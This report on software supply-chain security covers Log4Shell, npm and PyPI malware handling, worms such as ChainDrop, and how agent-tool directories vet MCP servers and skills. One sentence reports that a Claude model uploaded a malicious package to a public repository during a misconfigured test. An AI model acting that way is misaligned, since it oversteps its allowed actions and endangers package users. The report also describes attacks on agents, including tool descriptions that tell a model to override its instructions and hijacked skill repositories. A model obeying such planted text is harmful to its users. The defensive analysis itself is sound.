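In 2013 nobody knew which feature of which package needed an expert, so it is fairer to compare the response to Log4Shell with a programme that audits every popular package than with the one missing review. In late 2021 Log4j was the 252nd most downloaded component by one count that the Board cites, so auditing the top 300 would have included it. If each audit took 160 hours, about a month's work for one person, the programme would need 48,000 hours. A single US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours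 responding to Log4Shell on its own networks. The audits would have taken about one and a half times as long, and would have been well worth doing if they had found this one flaw.

An audit might well have missed the flaw, and its timing matters too. The Board noted that if anyone had found the flaw in a published version before November 2021, users would still have needed the same kind of response. A review before Log4j 2 became generally available in 2014 could have avoided nearly all of this work. An audit in 2020 would have given attackers less time, but thousands of other packages already contained Log4j by then.

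### Repair under pressure

Apache's team developed the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. The proposed changes were visible from 29 November and a test version of the release from 6 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that somebody had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. Attacks spread quickly, and the team brought its release forward to 10 December, 16 days after the first report.

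Researchers then found further flaws, and the team published three more security releases by 28 December. Most of its members were volunteers with other jobs. In GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, maintainer Christian Grobmeier recalls that some of the team stopped sleeping and that they felt they had to fix the problem within days or close the project.

The Log4j maintainers' release tools made their work harder. In *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Karwasz, the Apache officer responsible for the logging projects, writes that only a handful of people understood the release process, and they ran it on their own computers. A full build took hours, and if a test failed late, they had to start again. By September 2024 the team had automated the process and cut it to about 30 minutes. Automation like this speeds up every later repair without adding reviewers.

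Log4j still has only two active maintainers doing most of the work. The team now wants someone other than the author to review every change, so each of the two has to read everything the other writes. Karwasz admits that this is less fun for volunteers and that communities resist it.

### The copies that nobody updated

Once the fix was out, the speed of the response depended on users, many of whom didn't know they had Log4j. It often came inside another package or a commercial product, and the Apache team had no list of who used it. A *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's components, should help here. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used such lists, but none reported finding vulnerable copies that way, partly because the lists lacked version numbers and a common format.

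The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and overall exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. But nobody collected reliable figures on break-ins, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

Downloads are easier to count. Sonatype runs Maven Central, Java's main package registry, and sells tools for managing dependencies. Its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than 42 million downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions in 2025, or 13% of all Log4j downloads. Its earlier *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) gave nearly 40 million and the same percentage. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India.

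Progress seems to have stalled. According to SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*, Sonatype found a share of 40% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. SC Media describes the 13% as installations, but Sonatype counts downloads. An automated system that rebuilds a program a hundred times a day may download Log4j a hundred times, while a server that has run the same copy since 2020 doesn't appear in the figures.

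Other companies have looked at applications instead. ITPro's *Log4j* reports that two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode examined 38,278 applications containing Log4j and found the original flaw in 2.8%. A year later, Contrast Security put the share of Java applications with vulnerable Log4j builds at 12%, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. The two companies studied different customers and may have defined "vulnerable" differently, so the higher figure does not mean that the problem got worse.

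| Measured by | Period | Unit | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 2022 | Log4j downloads | 40% |
| Veracode | Late 2023 | Applications with Log4j | 2.8% |
| Sonatype | 2024 | Log4j downloads | 13% |
| Contrast Security | Late 2024 | Java applications | 12% |
| Sonatype | 2025 | Log4j downloads | 13% |

More reviewers for Log4j would not reduce these downloads of vulnerable versions, because a fixed version has been available since December 2021. Sonatype blames old version numbers that developers copy from one project to the next, and indirect dependencies that no team feels responsible for. Pinning dependencies to specific versions protected users of LiteLLM's container image from malware in March 2026, but it also keeps projects on vulnerable versions of Log4j years after the flaw became public.

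### Given enough eyeballs

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. In a longer version, he argued that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. That describes what happens after a problem shows itself, which is a more modest claim than the common reading that open code is safe because anybody can read it.

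The xz discovery fits that version well. Freund saw a symptom and had the source code to investigate. Before Freund published his findings, Florian Weimer had isolated the injected code and Vegard Nossum had written a script to detect vulnerable systems. Red Hat took the episode as a display of open source's strength, and the response was fast.

The xz-utils backdoor caused a noticeable symptom only because it was slow. The malicious litellm release of March 2026 was also found by luck, when a mistake by the attackers froze an engineer's laptop. If people usually find hidden code because attackers make mistakes, better-written backdoors may still be in use.

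Log4j logged events correctly for years while it contained the Log4Shell flaw, so ordinary users had no reason to examine how it handled lookups. Researchers could have read the code at any time, but they also had no reason to look until the flaw became public. They then found four more in Log4j between 14 and 28 December 2021, one of them in the long-abandoned version 1.

The probability formula for reviewers can make this more precise. If *n* independent people each notice a flaw with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

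1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For any *p* above zero, this approaches certainty as *n* grows, so in that sense the slogan is true. But someone who uses a logging library and glances at its code might have a *p* of one in a thousand, and it would take about 700 such people to match a single expert with a *p* of one half. If nobody knows the relevant attack, *p* is close to zero for everyone and adding people achieves almost nothing. The slogan also leaves out attackers, who can read the code too and can learn exactly where to look from a fix developed in public.

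### Why two famous failures cannot give a rate

xz-utils and Log4j are well known because of their security failures. Famous failures alone don't show how many thinly maintained packages cause no trouble or how many well-staffed ones fail.

Thin maintenance is also so common that it would turn up in most failures even if it did no harm. Zimmermann and colleagues found an average of 1.35 maintainers per npm package. Suppose four in five packages are thinly maintained and this has no effect on security. Two failures picked at random would then both come from thinly maintained packages 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Finding thin maintenance in both cases is therefore weak evidence that it caused them. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare failure rates between packages with few and many maintainers, adjusting for popularity, since popular packages attract more attackers and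 more scrutiny.

The two cases are better evidence of how failures happen, because their records are detailed. They show that an attacker can take over a project by helping with it, and that a competent team can approve a dangerous feature within a day. People who run a tool directory can't use them to estimate what share of its tools will fail in either way.

### What carries over to agent tools

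Locally run MCP servers are usually ordinary npm or PyPI packages, so many of them will have a single maintainer. Some will change hands when that person loses interest, and a registry's checks on publishers are little help at that point. Jia Tan's signatures on the malicious xz releases were genuine because Jia Tan was a maintainer. Likewise, anyone who receives or buys the account behind a server's name will pass the official MCP Registry's check.

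A directory could instead review a tool again whenever control of it changes. Some changes are easy to spot, such as the 370 moves to a different host that *Same Name, Different Server* found. At an hour each, one reviewer could check them all in about 62 working days. Checking only host changes would miss a handover like the one at xz, where the project kept its name and its founder but gained a second maintainer. To catch that kind of handover, a directory would need to know who can publish each tool and when that list changes.

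The xz attacker contributed for more than two years before adding the backdoor, and few tools would justify that much effort. The publisher of postmark-mcp did not need to take over an existing project and created a new package instead. Infiltration through a handover is therefore mainly a danger for the small number of packages that very many tools share, such as litellm.

Agent tools also lack some of the protection that limited the damage from xz. Linux distributions held the backdoored version in testing for a month, but a launcher such as uvx can install a new release within minutes. A delay like the one Freund noticed would also be harder to spot, because an agent often waits several seconds for a language model or a remote server, and few users would investigate an extra half-second.

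The main lesson of Log4Shell for agent tools is that vulnerable copies of a package can be hard to find. If researchers found a similar flaw in a package that thousands of MCP servers use, users of local servers would have to search the dependencies of every tool they had installed, much as companies did in December 2021. The operator of a remote server could protect all its users by updating one copy, which would have saved a great deal of work on Log4j. But those users can't see which packages the server contains, so they would have to trust the operator's claim that it had made the update.

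Skills may be the hardest to repair because so many copies of them exist. If the author corrects a dangerous instruction in the original, the copies don't change, and the author has no list of who has them.

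## How npm and PyPI stop malicious releases

Anyone with an account can publish a package on PyPI, and users can install it immediately. PyPI mainly removes malicious releases after publication, so the harm depends on how soon somebody notices a bad release and how soon the registry acts. npm worked the same way for most of its history, but in July 2026 it announced that it would scan releases before users could install them.

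### From upload to removal on PyPI

A malicious release on PyPI normally goes through these steps:

1. A publisher uploads the release, and users can install it at once.
2. Somebody outside PyPI finds the malicious code and reports it.
3. An administrator reads the report, looks at the code and at the history of the project and its owner, and decides whether the report is right.
4. If the case needs more investigation, the administrator quarantines the project in the meantime.
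5. The administrator removes the malicious code from PyPI, or lifts the quarantine if the report was wrong.

Quarantine is useful because removing a project destroys its history, which makes a mistaken removal hard to undo. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the year to August 2024, describes how the registry added quarantine. PyPI has since made it a standard status that installation tools can read and use to warn people who already depend on the project.

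Malicious packages don't always come from criminals. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a Claude model had uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a misconfigured security test.

The second step depends on a small group of outsiders. By August 2024, PyPI had received reports from 76 people or organisations. Three of them had each sent more than 200, and together probably supplied about half of the total. Any logged-in user can report a project with a button, and trusted reporters can also send reports directly from their scanning programs.

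### How long a decision takes

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 (PyPI, 2025). Its staff dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days.

Judging the reports takes very little of this time. In the year to August 2024, PyPI resolved over 90% of issues in under 24 hours, and more than 95% of those took under a minute to handle. If the reports of 2025 were similar, about 1,750 of them took less than 30 hours in total. Even if each of the other 250 took two hours, the whole year's reports would take one person about 530 hours, or 13 weeks of work.

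In 2023 PyPI had four administrators, who received malware reports through a shared email address. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* noted that responses took longer at night, at weekends and on holidays. PyPI still had no round-the-clock team in 2024, when one report waited about 6,000 minutes, or just over four days, across the Fourth of July weekend. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026), an unofficial guide, describes a safety team of one full-time engineer and a handful of volunteer administrators.

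PyPI therefore seems to need administrators on duty for more of the day more than it needs extra capacity to judge reports. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one administrator on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Most of them would have little to do on most shifts. New projects arrived about twice as fast in spring 2026 as on average in 2025. If reports doubled too, the one-minute decisions would still take little more than an hour a week.

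The one-minute figure probably leaves out work that administrators do outside the system that records their cases. It also covers only the time spent judging a report, after somebody else has found the malicious code and explained where it is. Publishers uploaded 3.9 million files to PyPI in 2025, about 1,950 for every malware report. Researchers would need far more time to search all of those files by hand than administrators spend on reports.

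### LiteLLM and telnyx

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that few people install. In March 2026, attackers instead put malicious code into two established packages, litellm and telnyx, the latter from a communications company. Both projects had lost their publishing credentials to the compromised scanner Trivy, which they referred to by a label that attackers could point at different code.

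PyPI published the timeline of each attack:

| | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| Quarantine | By staff | Automatic |

The malicious litellm versions were downloaded 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. Roughly 56,000 of those downloads came between the first report and the quarantine. If judging that report took one minute, fewer than 800 of them happened during that minute.

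Some of the other 71 minutes may have been spent on necessary work. Quarantining litellm by mistake would break many automated builds, while the same mistake with an obscure package would inconvenience hardly anyone. An administrator therefore has good reason to spend more than a minute on a report about a widely used package.

PyPI didn't need an administrator to quarantine telnyx. It quarantines a project automatically when the reports against it carry enough weight, and it gives more weight to reports from trusted reporters. Telnyx still stayed up 70 minutes longer than litellm, most likely because the first report didn't carry enough weight alone. If litellm had been exposed for as long as telnyx, about 174,000 people and automated systems would have downloaded its malicious versions.

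One attack of each kind is too few to tell whether automatic quarantine is generally slower. PyPI could speed up quarantine by acting on a single trusted report, but then one mistaken or compromised reporter could block any package. Having more reporters scan new releases immediately would shorten both of telnyx's delays without that risk.

### npm's scan before release

GitHub, which runs npm, deals with many more detections than PyPI. In April 2026 GitHub reported that developers published over 30,000 packages a day on npm and that hundreds of these contained malicious code. It scanned every version, and a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. If there were 300 detections a day and each took ten minutes to review, GitHub would need nine reviewers working six hours a day. At one minute each, a single reviewer could finish in five hours.

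GitHub kept a person in the process because of false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 daily releases, automatic blocking would stop 300 legitimate ones.

On 28 July 2026, GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* that npm would scan packages before making them available. The scan typically takes about five minutes, and npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Publishers may be able to appeal a block. Legitimate security tools can look like malware, so npm asks their maintainers to declare what the tools do and why.

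OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change because a malicious package does no harm if nobody can install it. But the article argues that GitHub can't have people confirm hundreds of detections a day within five minutes, so it must now be blocking packages automatically, which GitHub described in April as too disruptive. This is plausible for the clearest cases, but doubtful packages can still wait for a person, since five minutes is only the typical time and npm can hold a package for as long as a review takes.

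Now that npm holds doubtful packages for review instead of publishing them first, a shortage of reviewers delays publishers rather than exposing users to malware. A delayed publisher may be honest and trying to release an urgent fix, and GitHub has promised no maximum delay.

OpenSourceMalware also reports that thousands of packages that credible researchers had identified as malicious were still on npm. If so, npm has a backlog of packages to remove, and scanning new releases won't clear it. PyPI's record doesn't suggest a similar backlog. Some malware also goes unnoticed for long periods, and faster handling of reports doesn't help until someone reports it. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023.

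### From Shai-Hulud to ChainDrop

GitHub learned of an attack called Shai-Hulud on 14 September 2025. Shai-Hulud was a *worm*, malware that spreads by itself. It worked in a loop:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and npm automatically ran a script that came with it.
2. The script searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, including the tokens that let the developer publish on npm.
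3. The worm used those tokens to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages.
4. Other developers installed these versions, and the loop began again on their machines.

According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

Response time matters even more with a worm than it did with litellm. Malicious downloads of litellm accumulated at a steady rate, so each hour of delay did about the same harm. With a worm, each hour of delay can do more harm than the last. If each infected publisher infects two more within an hour, the first publisher leads to eight new infections in the third hour and 64 in the sixth.

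In May 2026, people claiming to belong to a group called TeamPCP released the worm's source code and invited others to adapt it, so new attackers no longer had to write their own. On 1 June, an attacker bypassed code review and compromised at least 32 packages published under Red Hat's name, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

npm removed the step that had started the loop. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the next version of its installation program would no longer run dependencies' scripts during installation unless the user had approved them. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, dates the general release to 8 July.

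This default needs no reviewers, but it protects only people who upgrade, and only against code that runs during installation. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on AsyncAPI, a widely used set of npm packages, in which the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package. Attackers may have been adapting to the new default. It had been in place for only six days, which is a short time to adapt, but GitHub had announced the change in June.

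ChainDrop, the next large worm, began on 4 August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. They published infected versions of keyv and related packages, and the worm spread to other publishers through stolen tokens. It used an installation script, which npm's new default would have blocked for anyone who had upgraded and not approved the script. According to BTW Media, attackers could also use stolen GitHub access to add commands to the configuration files of Claude and the code editor VS Code.

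ChainDrop came a week after npm announced its scan. OpenSourceMalware had pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date, so it is unclear whether the scan missed these releases or wasn't yet running.

Reports of ChainDrop's size range from about 400 to more than 1,300, but the 1,300 figure counts package versions, while the smaller ones count packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes the security company Aikido, which found at least 868 packages across 1,381 versions. Microsoft reported more than 400 packages and Muncaster more than 430. BTW Media cites another security company, StepSecurity, which counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions.

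Some of these differences come from timing, because the worm was still spreading as the companies counted. But StepSecurity listed fewer packages than Aikido and many more versions, so the two lists must also differ in what they include. The safest summary is that ChainDrop infected at least 868 packages, with at least 2,212 malicious versions. The two billion monthly downloads are a measure of how popular the affected packages normally are, not of how many machines were infected.

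### Stolen passwords and tokens

Most of these attacks began with a stolen account or token, so both registries have tried to make stolen credentials less useful. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the beginning of 2024. A publisher must enter a password and also prove they have a second item, such as a phone that generates short-lived codes or a physical security key.

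Attackers can still steal two-factor codes. In July 2025 they set up a fake PyPI login page that passed each victim's code to the real site within a fraction of a second. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, they used this access to create publishing tokens and upload two malicious releases of num2words, a package that writes numbers out as words. A security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site. PyPI reported that by the end of 2025, more than 52% of its active users had set up a second factor that resists such attacks.

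Automated build systems create another gap, because they publish releases with nobody present to enter a code. They traditionally hold a token that works for months or years, and anyone who copies it can publish. *Trusted publishing* replaces this token with a credential that soon expires, so there is no lasting token for malware to find. The maintainer specifies in the registry which repository and build process may publish the package. When the build runs, the build service sends the registry a signed statement of the project's identity, and the registry returns the temporary credential.

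More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and it accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded that year. litellm and telnyx both adopted it after the attacks. On npm, trusted publishing supported only a few build services and could not be used for a new package's first release, according to Socket, which sells package security tools.

npm has been closing the remaining gaps. Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, reports that a trusted publishing setting now expires unless the project publishes successfully with it within 48 hours. A forgotten setting can therefore no longer authorise a release months later. npm also plans to stop tokens that skip two-factor authentication from publishing directly, with a target date of January 2027.

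PyPI closed a different gap in July 2026, when it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Until then, somebody with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a release that was years old. Users who had pinned that version might receive the new file, unless they used a lock file with checksums. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that PyPI knew of no such attack. Some honest projects added files late to support new versions of Python, so PyPI checked how many the rule would affect. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The rule therefore inconveniences few honest publishers, and administrators no longer have to work out which files in an old release are safe.

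### What provenance proves

*Provenance* is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a release. A service such as GitHub Actions, which builds software from code on GitHub, creates the record automatically and enters it in a public log. Users can check that the package they downloaded matches the record. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI came with a signed record of this kind.

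Provenance helps most when a release unexpectedly lacks it. If a project has always published from its repository and one release has no provenance record, somebody may have uploaded it with a stolen token. The malicious litellm releases of March bypassed the project's repository, so checking for missing provenance could have exposed them if the project had already been using it. GitHub has begun to offer this kind of check to large customers in a *package firewall*, which sits between their machines and the registries and can check for releases with weaker provenance records than earlier releases had (GitHub, 2026).

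Attackers can get past this check by using the project's own build process. In the ChainDrop attack, they added malicious files to keyv's repository and immediately made a release, which GitHub Actions built and signed with a correct record. On 28 August, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code-generation package, and all ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

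An attack on 9 September involved an agent tool, the npm package dforge-mcp, which is an MCP server. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which named the malware GHAPPIER. The attacker could already change the project's main code, perhaps because malware had infected a developer's computer. The attacker edited three lines so that every change to that code would start the release process. Fourteen minutes later, a second edit let the process publish with nobody present.

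The first malicious version didn't install properly. The second was the newest version for nearly 36 minutes. It added one line to a 99-kilobyte file, and that line eventually gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. The code ran when the MCP server started, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it. The release also had valid provenance, and the public log still lists the attacker's change as its source.

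CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm. Every step used the stolen account's own permissions. Trusted publishing had removed the long-lived token, but anyone who could change the main code could now publish a release. A release can have valid provenance, which proves where it was built, even if only the attacker has read the code. On these three occasions, the provenance probably made the malware look more trustworthy.

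### Asking a maintainer to approve

npm has offered maintainers a further check since May 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that with *staged publishing*, a build system places a finished release in a waiting area, and users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing and allowing the build system only to submit releases.

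That setup might well have stopped the dforge-mcp attack. The malicious version would have waited for approval, and the maintainer would probably have questioned it, since nobody on the project had started a release. Noticing an unexpected release takes seconds and doesn't require reading any code. Staged publishing can therefore block many stolen-credential attacks, even in a project with one maintainer and no time for code review.

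The check is much weaker when the maintainer expects a release. An attacker could add a malicious change shortly before a planned release, and a maintainer who approves the release without looking at the changes would publish it. Staged publishing also can't stop a malicious maintainer like Jia Tan, who would have approved the release. In LiteLLM's October attack, the attacker used a second stolen account to give an approval that the project's own release process required.

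npm projects that still use tokens can now create ones that can submit releases for approval but can't publish them directly. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still make other changes, such as choosing which version carries the "latest" label. Someone who stole a token could use this to point users back to an old version with a known vulnerability. PyPI doesn't have staged publishing yet, but it plans to add release previews once Python's developers have agreed on a standard.

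### Cooldowns

Users can also protect themselves with a cooldown, which excludes versions released too recently. On the day of the March attack, a user with a three-day cooldown would have received the newest litellm version that was at least three days old. The malicious versions would never have reached that age, because PyPI quarantined them after two and a half hours. Three days is 28 times as long as litellm's exposure and 19 times as long as telnyx's.

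Cooldowns have become much easier to use. The Python installer uv already supported them in March, and pip, the standard installer, has the same feature in version 26.1, according to longform.social. A developer sets the waiting time once for the whole machine. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. GitHub's reasoning, quoted in SecurityWeek, is that this covers the period when most such attacks occur without delaying updates longer than necessary.

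A three-day cooldown would not have protected users from the xz-utils backdoor or from the npm packages that had carried malware since 2023. Attackers could also write code that does nothing for the first three days. This might fool a user who watches for strange behaviour, but a scanner that reads the code could still find it.

Critics object that cooldowns delay security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate exempt such fixes, but they can recognise one only if someone has published a notice linking the vulnerability to the new version. Installers such as pip and uv apply the same wait to every release unless the user overrides it, so PyPI advises people to combine cooldowns with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. The objection therefore still applies to fixes that maintainers release without a notice, and to users who never check for notices.

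The other common objection is that a cooldown works only if somebody else examines the release first. GitHub replies that researchers and automated scanners check new releases during the wait, so nobody has to become a victim. The strength of this reply depends on who finds the malware, and the litellm figures show how much that matters.

There were about 62,000 malicious downloads before the first report. Suppose half of the people and systems that took the newest version had used a cooldown, cutting downloads from 780 to 390 a minute. If a scanner had made the first report, it would still have come after 79 minutes, and total downloads would have halved from about 120,000 to about 60,000.

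If the first report came from a victim, the result is different. Suppose each download has the same small chance of leading to a report. It then takes about 62,000 downloads to produce the first one, however slowly they arrive. At half the rate this takes twice as long, 158 minutes, and the total becomes:

62,000 + 390 × 72 ≈ 90,000 downloads

The cooldowns would then have prevented about 29,000 downloads instead of 60,000. They would have protected everyone who used them, but everyone else would have been exposed for longer.

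The evidence on who reports first is mixed. Victims helped expose the litellm attack, but trusted reporters triggered the telnyx quarantine, and several of PyPI's outside partners regularly scan new packages. Scanners may therefore find most malware in new packages, while reports from victims still help expose attacks on established ones. As more users adopt cooldowns, registries will receive fewer reports from victims and depend more on scanners that examine every release as soon as it appears.

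## How directories of agent tools decide what to list

npm and PyPI hold the files they distribute, so their staff can scan, quarantine or delete a bad release. Most directories of agent tools hold only a description and an address. If a listed tool turns out to be harmful, the directory can drop the entry, but the code stays wherever its publisher put it. A directory's best chance to protect users therefore comes when it decides what to list, and the large directories make that decision in very different ways.

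### The official MCP Registry

The MCP Registry lists a server once its publisher has proved ownership of the name. Under the registry's moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. They advise anyone who uses the registry's data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

The policy suits the project's resources. At the launch in September 2025, the project had 16 early contributors from at least nine companies (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Reviewing each new server for ten minutes would now take about 21 full-time reviewers, more than that whole group.

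The maintainers leave code checks to package registries and other catalogues, so how much a server's code is checked depends on how its publisher distributes it.

A local server on npm is checked the most, because npm scans new packages for malware. But that scan won't catch an accidental mistake in a login check. A server with such a flaw can stay on npm and in the MCP Registry, and it reaches users unless a catalogue decides to look for vulnerabilities. After correcting for false alarms, *Same Name, Different Server* estimates that about 7.6% of the 14,353 servers it scanned, or roughly 1,090, had a serious weakness. Most of these were open to connections they should have refused. The paper's scan matched patterns in code and did not prove that anyone could exploit the weaknesses.

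Some publishers instead put the server in a single file on a GitHub release page, where no package registry handles it. The publisher must state the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The MCP Registry does not check the hash, but the user's application does before installing. A match shows that the user has the file the publisher intended, but it does not protect the user from a malicious publisher.

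Remote servers get the least attention. In the August 2026 census, 26.9% of version records declared no package, so package registries had no code to scan. The MCP Registry also accepts closed-source servers. According to the *MCP Registry Census*, 5,755 of the 25,423 servers listed on 28 August named no source repository. Only the catalogues' own checks remain for these servers, and those are optional. The Registry's data format lets a catalogue record when it last scanned a server and how many vulnerabilities it found, but doesn't require it to.

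So nobody has the job of checking listed servers for vulnerabilities or remote ones for malicious code. A good catalogue may do both, but users would have to find out whether theirs does.

Removal has similar gaps. The MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks people to report a malicious server to the package registry and then open an issue on GitHub. A remote server has no package registry. If the maintainers agree with the report, they mark the server "deleted", but its entry stays readable in the data and each catalogue decides whether to drop it. Marking or dropping the entry does not disconnect agents that already use the server.

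The maintainers also seem to struggle with rules that a computer could enforce. Their policy is to remove servers that don't work, yet Afsar found that 37.5% of a random sample of the Registry's npm servers never started. The Registry doesn't let authors withdraw their own servers, so removing broken ones is left to the maintainers.

### Anthropic's Community and Verified labels

Anthropic's directory lists *connectors*, its name for MCP servers that people can add to Claude. In 2025, Anthropic reviewed each submission before listing it. Now it automatically scans each submission for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it with the label Community. An automated process may select a listing that looks highly useful to Claude users for further review, in which reviewers test each tool by hand before labeling the connector Verified. Developers can't apply for this review.

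When people review every submission, a surge lengthens everyone's wait. Under the new process, a surge mostly means more work for the scanner, and Anthropic can limit the number of connectors it sends to reviewers to what they can handle. The drawback is that a connector can reach users before any person has examined it.

Anthropic's checklist for developers describes what a connector must do to pass review. Many of the rules concern the descriptions Claude reads when it chooses a tool. A description must match what the tool does and must not tell Claude to override its other instructions or fetch new ones from elsewhere. Developers must also separate tools that only read data from tools that change or delete it, and label each kind correctly. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, so a deletion tool labeled read-only could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.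 Some uses, such as transferring money, are not allowed.

A tester can check most of this from outside by reading the descriptions and calling the tools, and the checklist does not ask for source code. Such a test can miss harmful behavior. If the malicious version of postmark-mcp had been submitted as a connector, it would have sent the tester's email and reported success while sending a hidden copy to an attacker. A reviewer would have caught this only by reading the code or watching where the server sent its data.

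Anthropic writes that verification "isn't a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform", and that developers can change their tools after the review. Before a user adds a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth. Once the connector is added, its tools have the same access as any other connector's, so the Community label protects only users who act on it.

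### OpenAI's queue

OpenAI reviews each tool before listing it. It did the same with ChatGPT plugins, its first system for outside tools, launched in 2023. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mandatory plugin review with automated and human checks. The reviewers' job was fairly well defined, because each plugin came with a file listing every operation it offered, and its code ran on the provider's own machines. OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. The paper attributes the system's low adoption to the programming skill it required and the narrow range of things a plugin could do, not to the review.

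In 2026, developers on OpenAI's forum described waiting weeks or months for a decision on their submissions. OpenAI staff explained that submissions had increased. We can't estimate the typical wait from these posts because they are individual cases, and people who get a quick answer have little reason to post.

The staff's explanation is plausible, because even a small shortfall in review capacity produces waits of this length. Suppose ten reviewers can together judge 50 submissions a day, but 60 arrive. After 100 days, 1,000 submissions are waiting and a new one waits 20 days. After 200 days, a new one waits 40 days. Hiring two more reviewers would stop the queue from growing, but shortening it would require more than two.

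As with the packages that npm holds for review, a shortage of reviewers at OpenAI delays developers rather than endangering users. Users would be at risk if reviewers responded to complaints by spending less time on each tool, which would be hard to see from outside the company.

### ClawHub before and after scanning

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. At first, it had very few requirements for listing a skill. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of 2,857 skills on ClawHub, or about 12%, were malicious. ClawHub then added automated scanning.

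Li and colleagues give a larger figure for the same month. They describe a coordinated campaign that used at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace to steal login details, but they don't name the marketplace. If it was ClawHub, adding the two figures would probably count some skills twice.

Holzbauer and colleagues report that by March ClawHub was using both VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and its own scanner based on a language model. ClawHub had 18,412 skills on 9 March. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken one person about 510 six-hour days, which is probably why ClawHub chose software.

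The scanners seem to have served more to warn users than to keep skills out. They flagged nearly half of ClawHub's skills, yet Holzbauer and colleagues could still download all 16,755 they had indexed. Blocking every flagged skill would have removed nearly half the marketplace's skills, and many of the flags were probably false alarms. But if half the skills carry a warning, users will soon learn to ignore it. The scanners also missed some harmful skills.

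This may explain why two studies describe the same kind of marketplace so differently. Holzbauer and colleagues write that ClawHub reviews uploaded skills, while Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces do not require a security review. A scan that adds a warning and leaves the skill available could fit either description.

Attacks through skills continued after the marketplaces began scanning. Li and colleagues cite a campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It collected passwords and keys from developers' computers and automated build systems. A build system may install the same skill many times a day, so there were probably far fewer victims than installations.

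### Skills in abandoned repositories

Two other marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, list skills that sit in other people's GitHub repositories. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and scans them with more than 50 rules. Skills.sh has no submission step. It adds a skill to its list when somebody installs it with the Skills.sh command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on. Both marketplaces' command-line tools fetch the skill from GitHub, which exposes users to an attack that needs no stolen password:

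1. A developer publishes a skill on GitHub, and the marketplace records its address.
2. The developer renames their GitHub account, which frees the old name.
3. An attacker registers the old name and creates a repository with the same name as before.
4. The marketplace's entry now leads to the attacker's skill.

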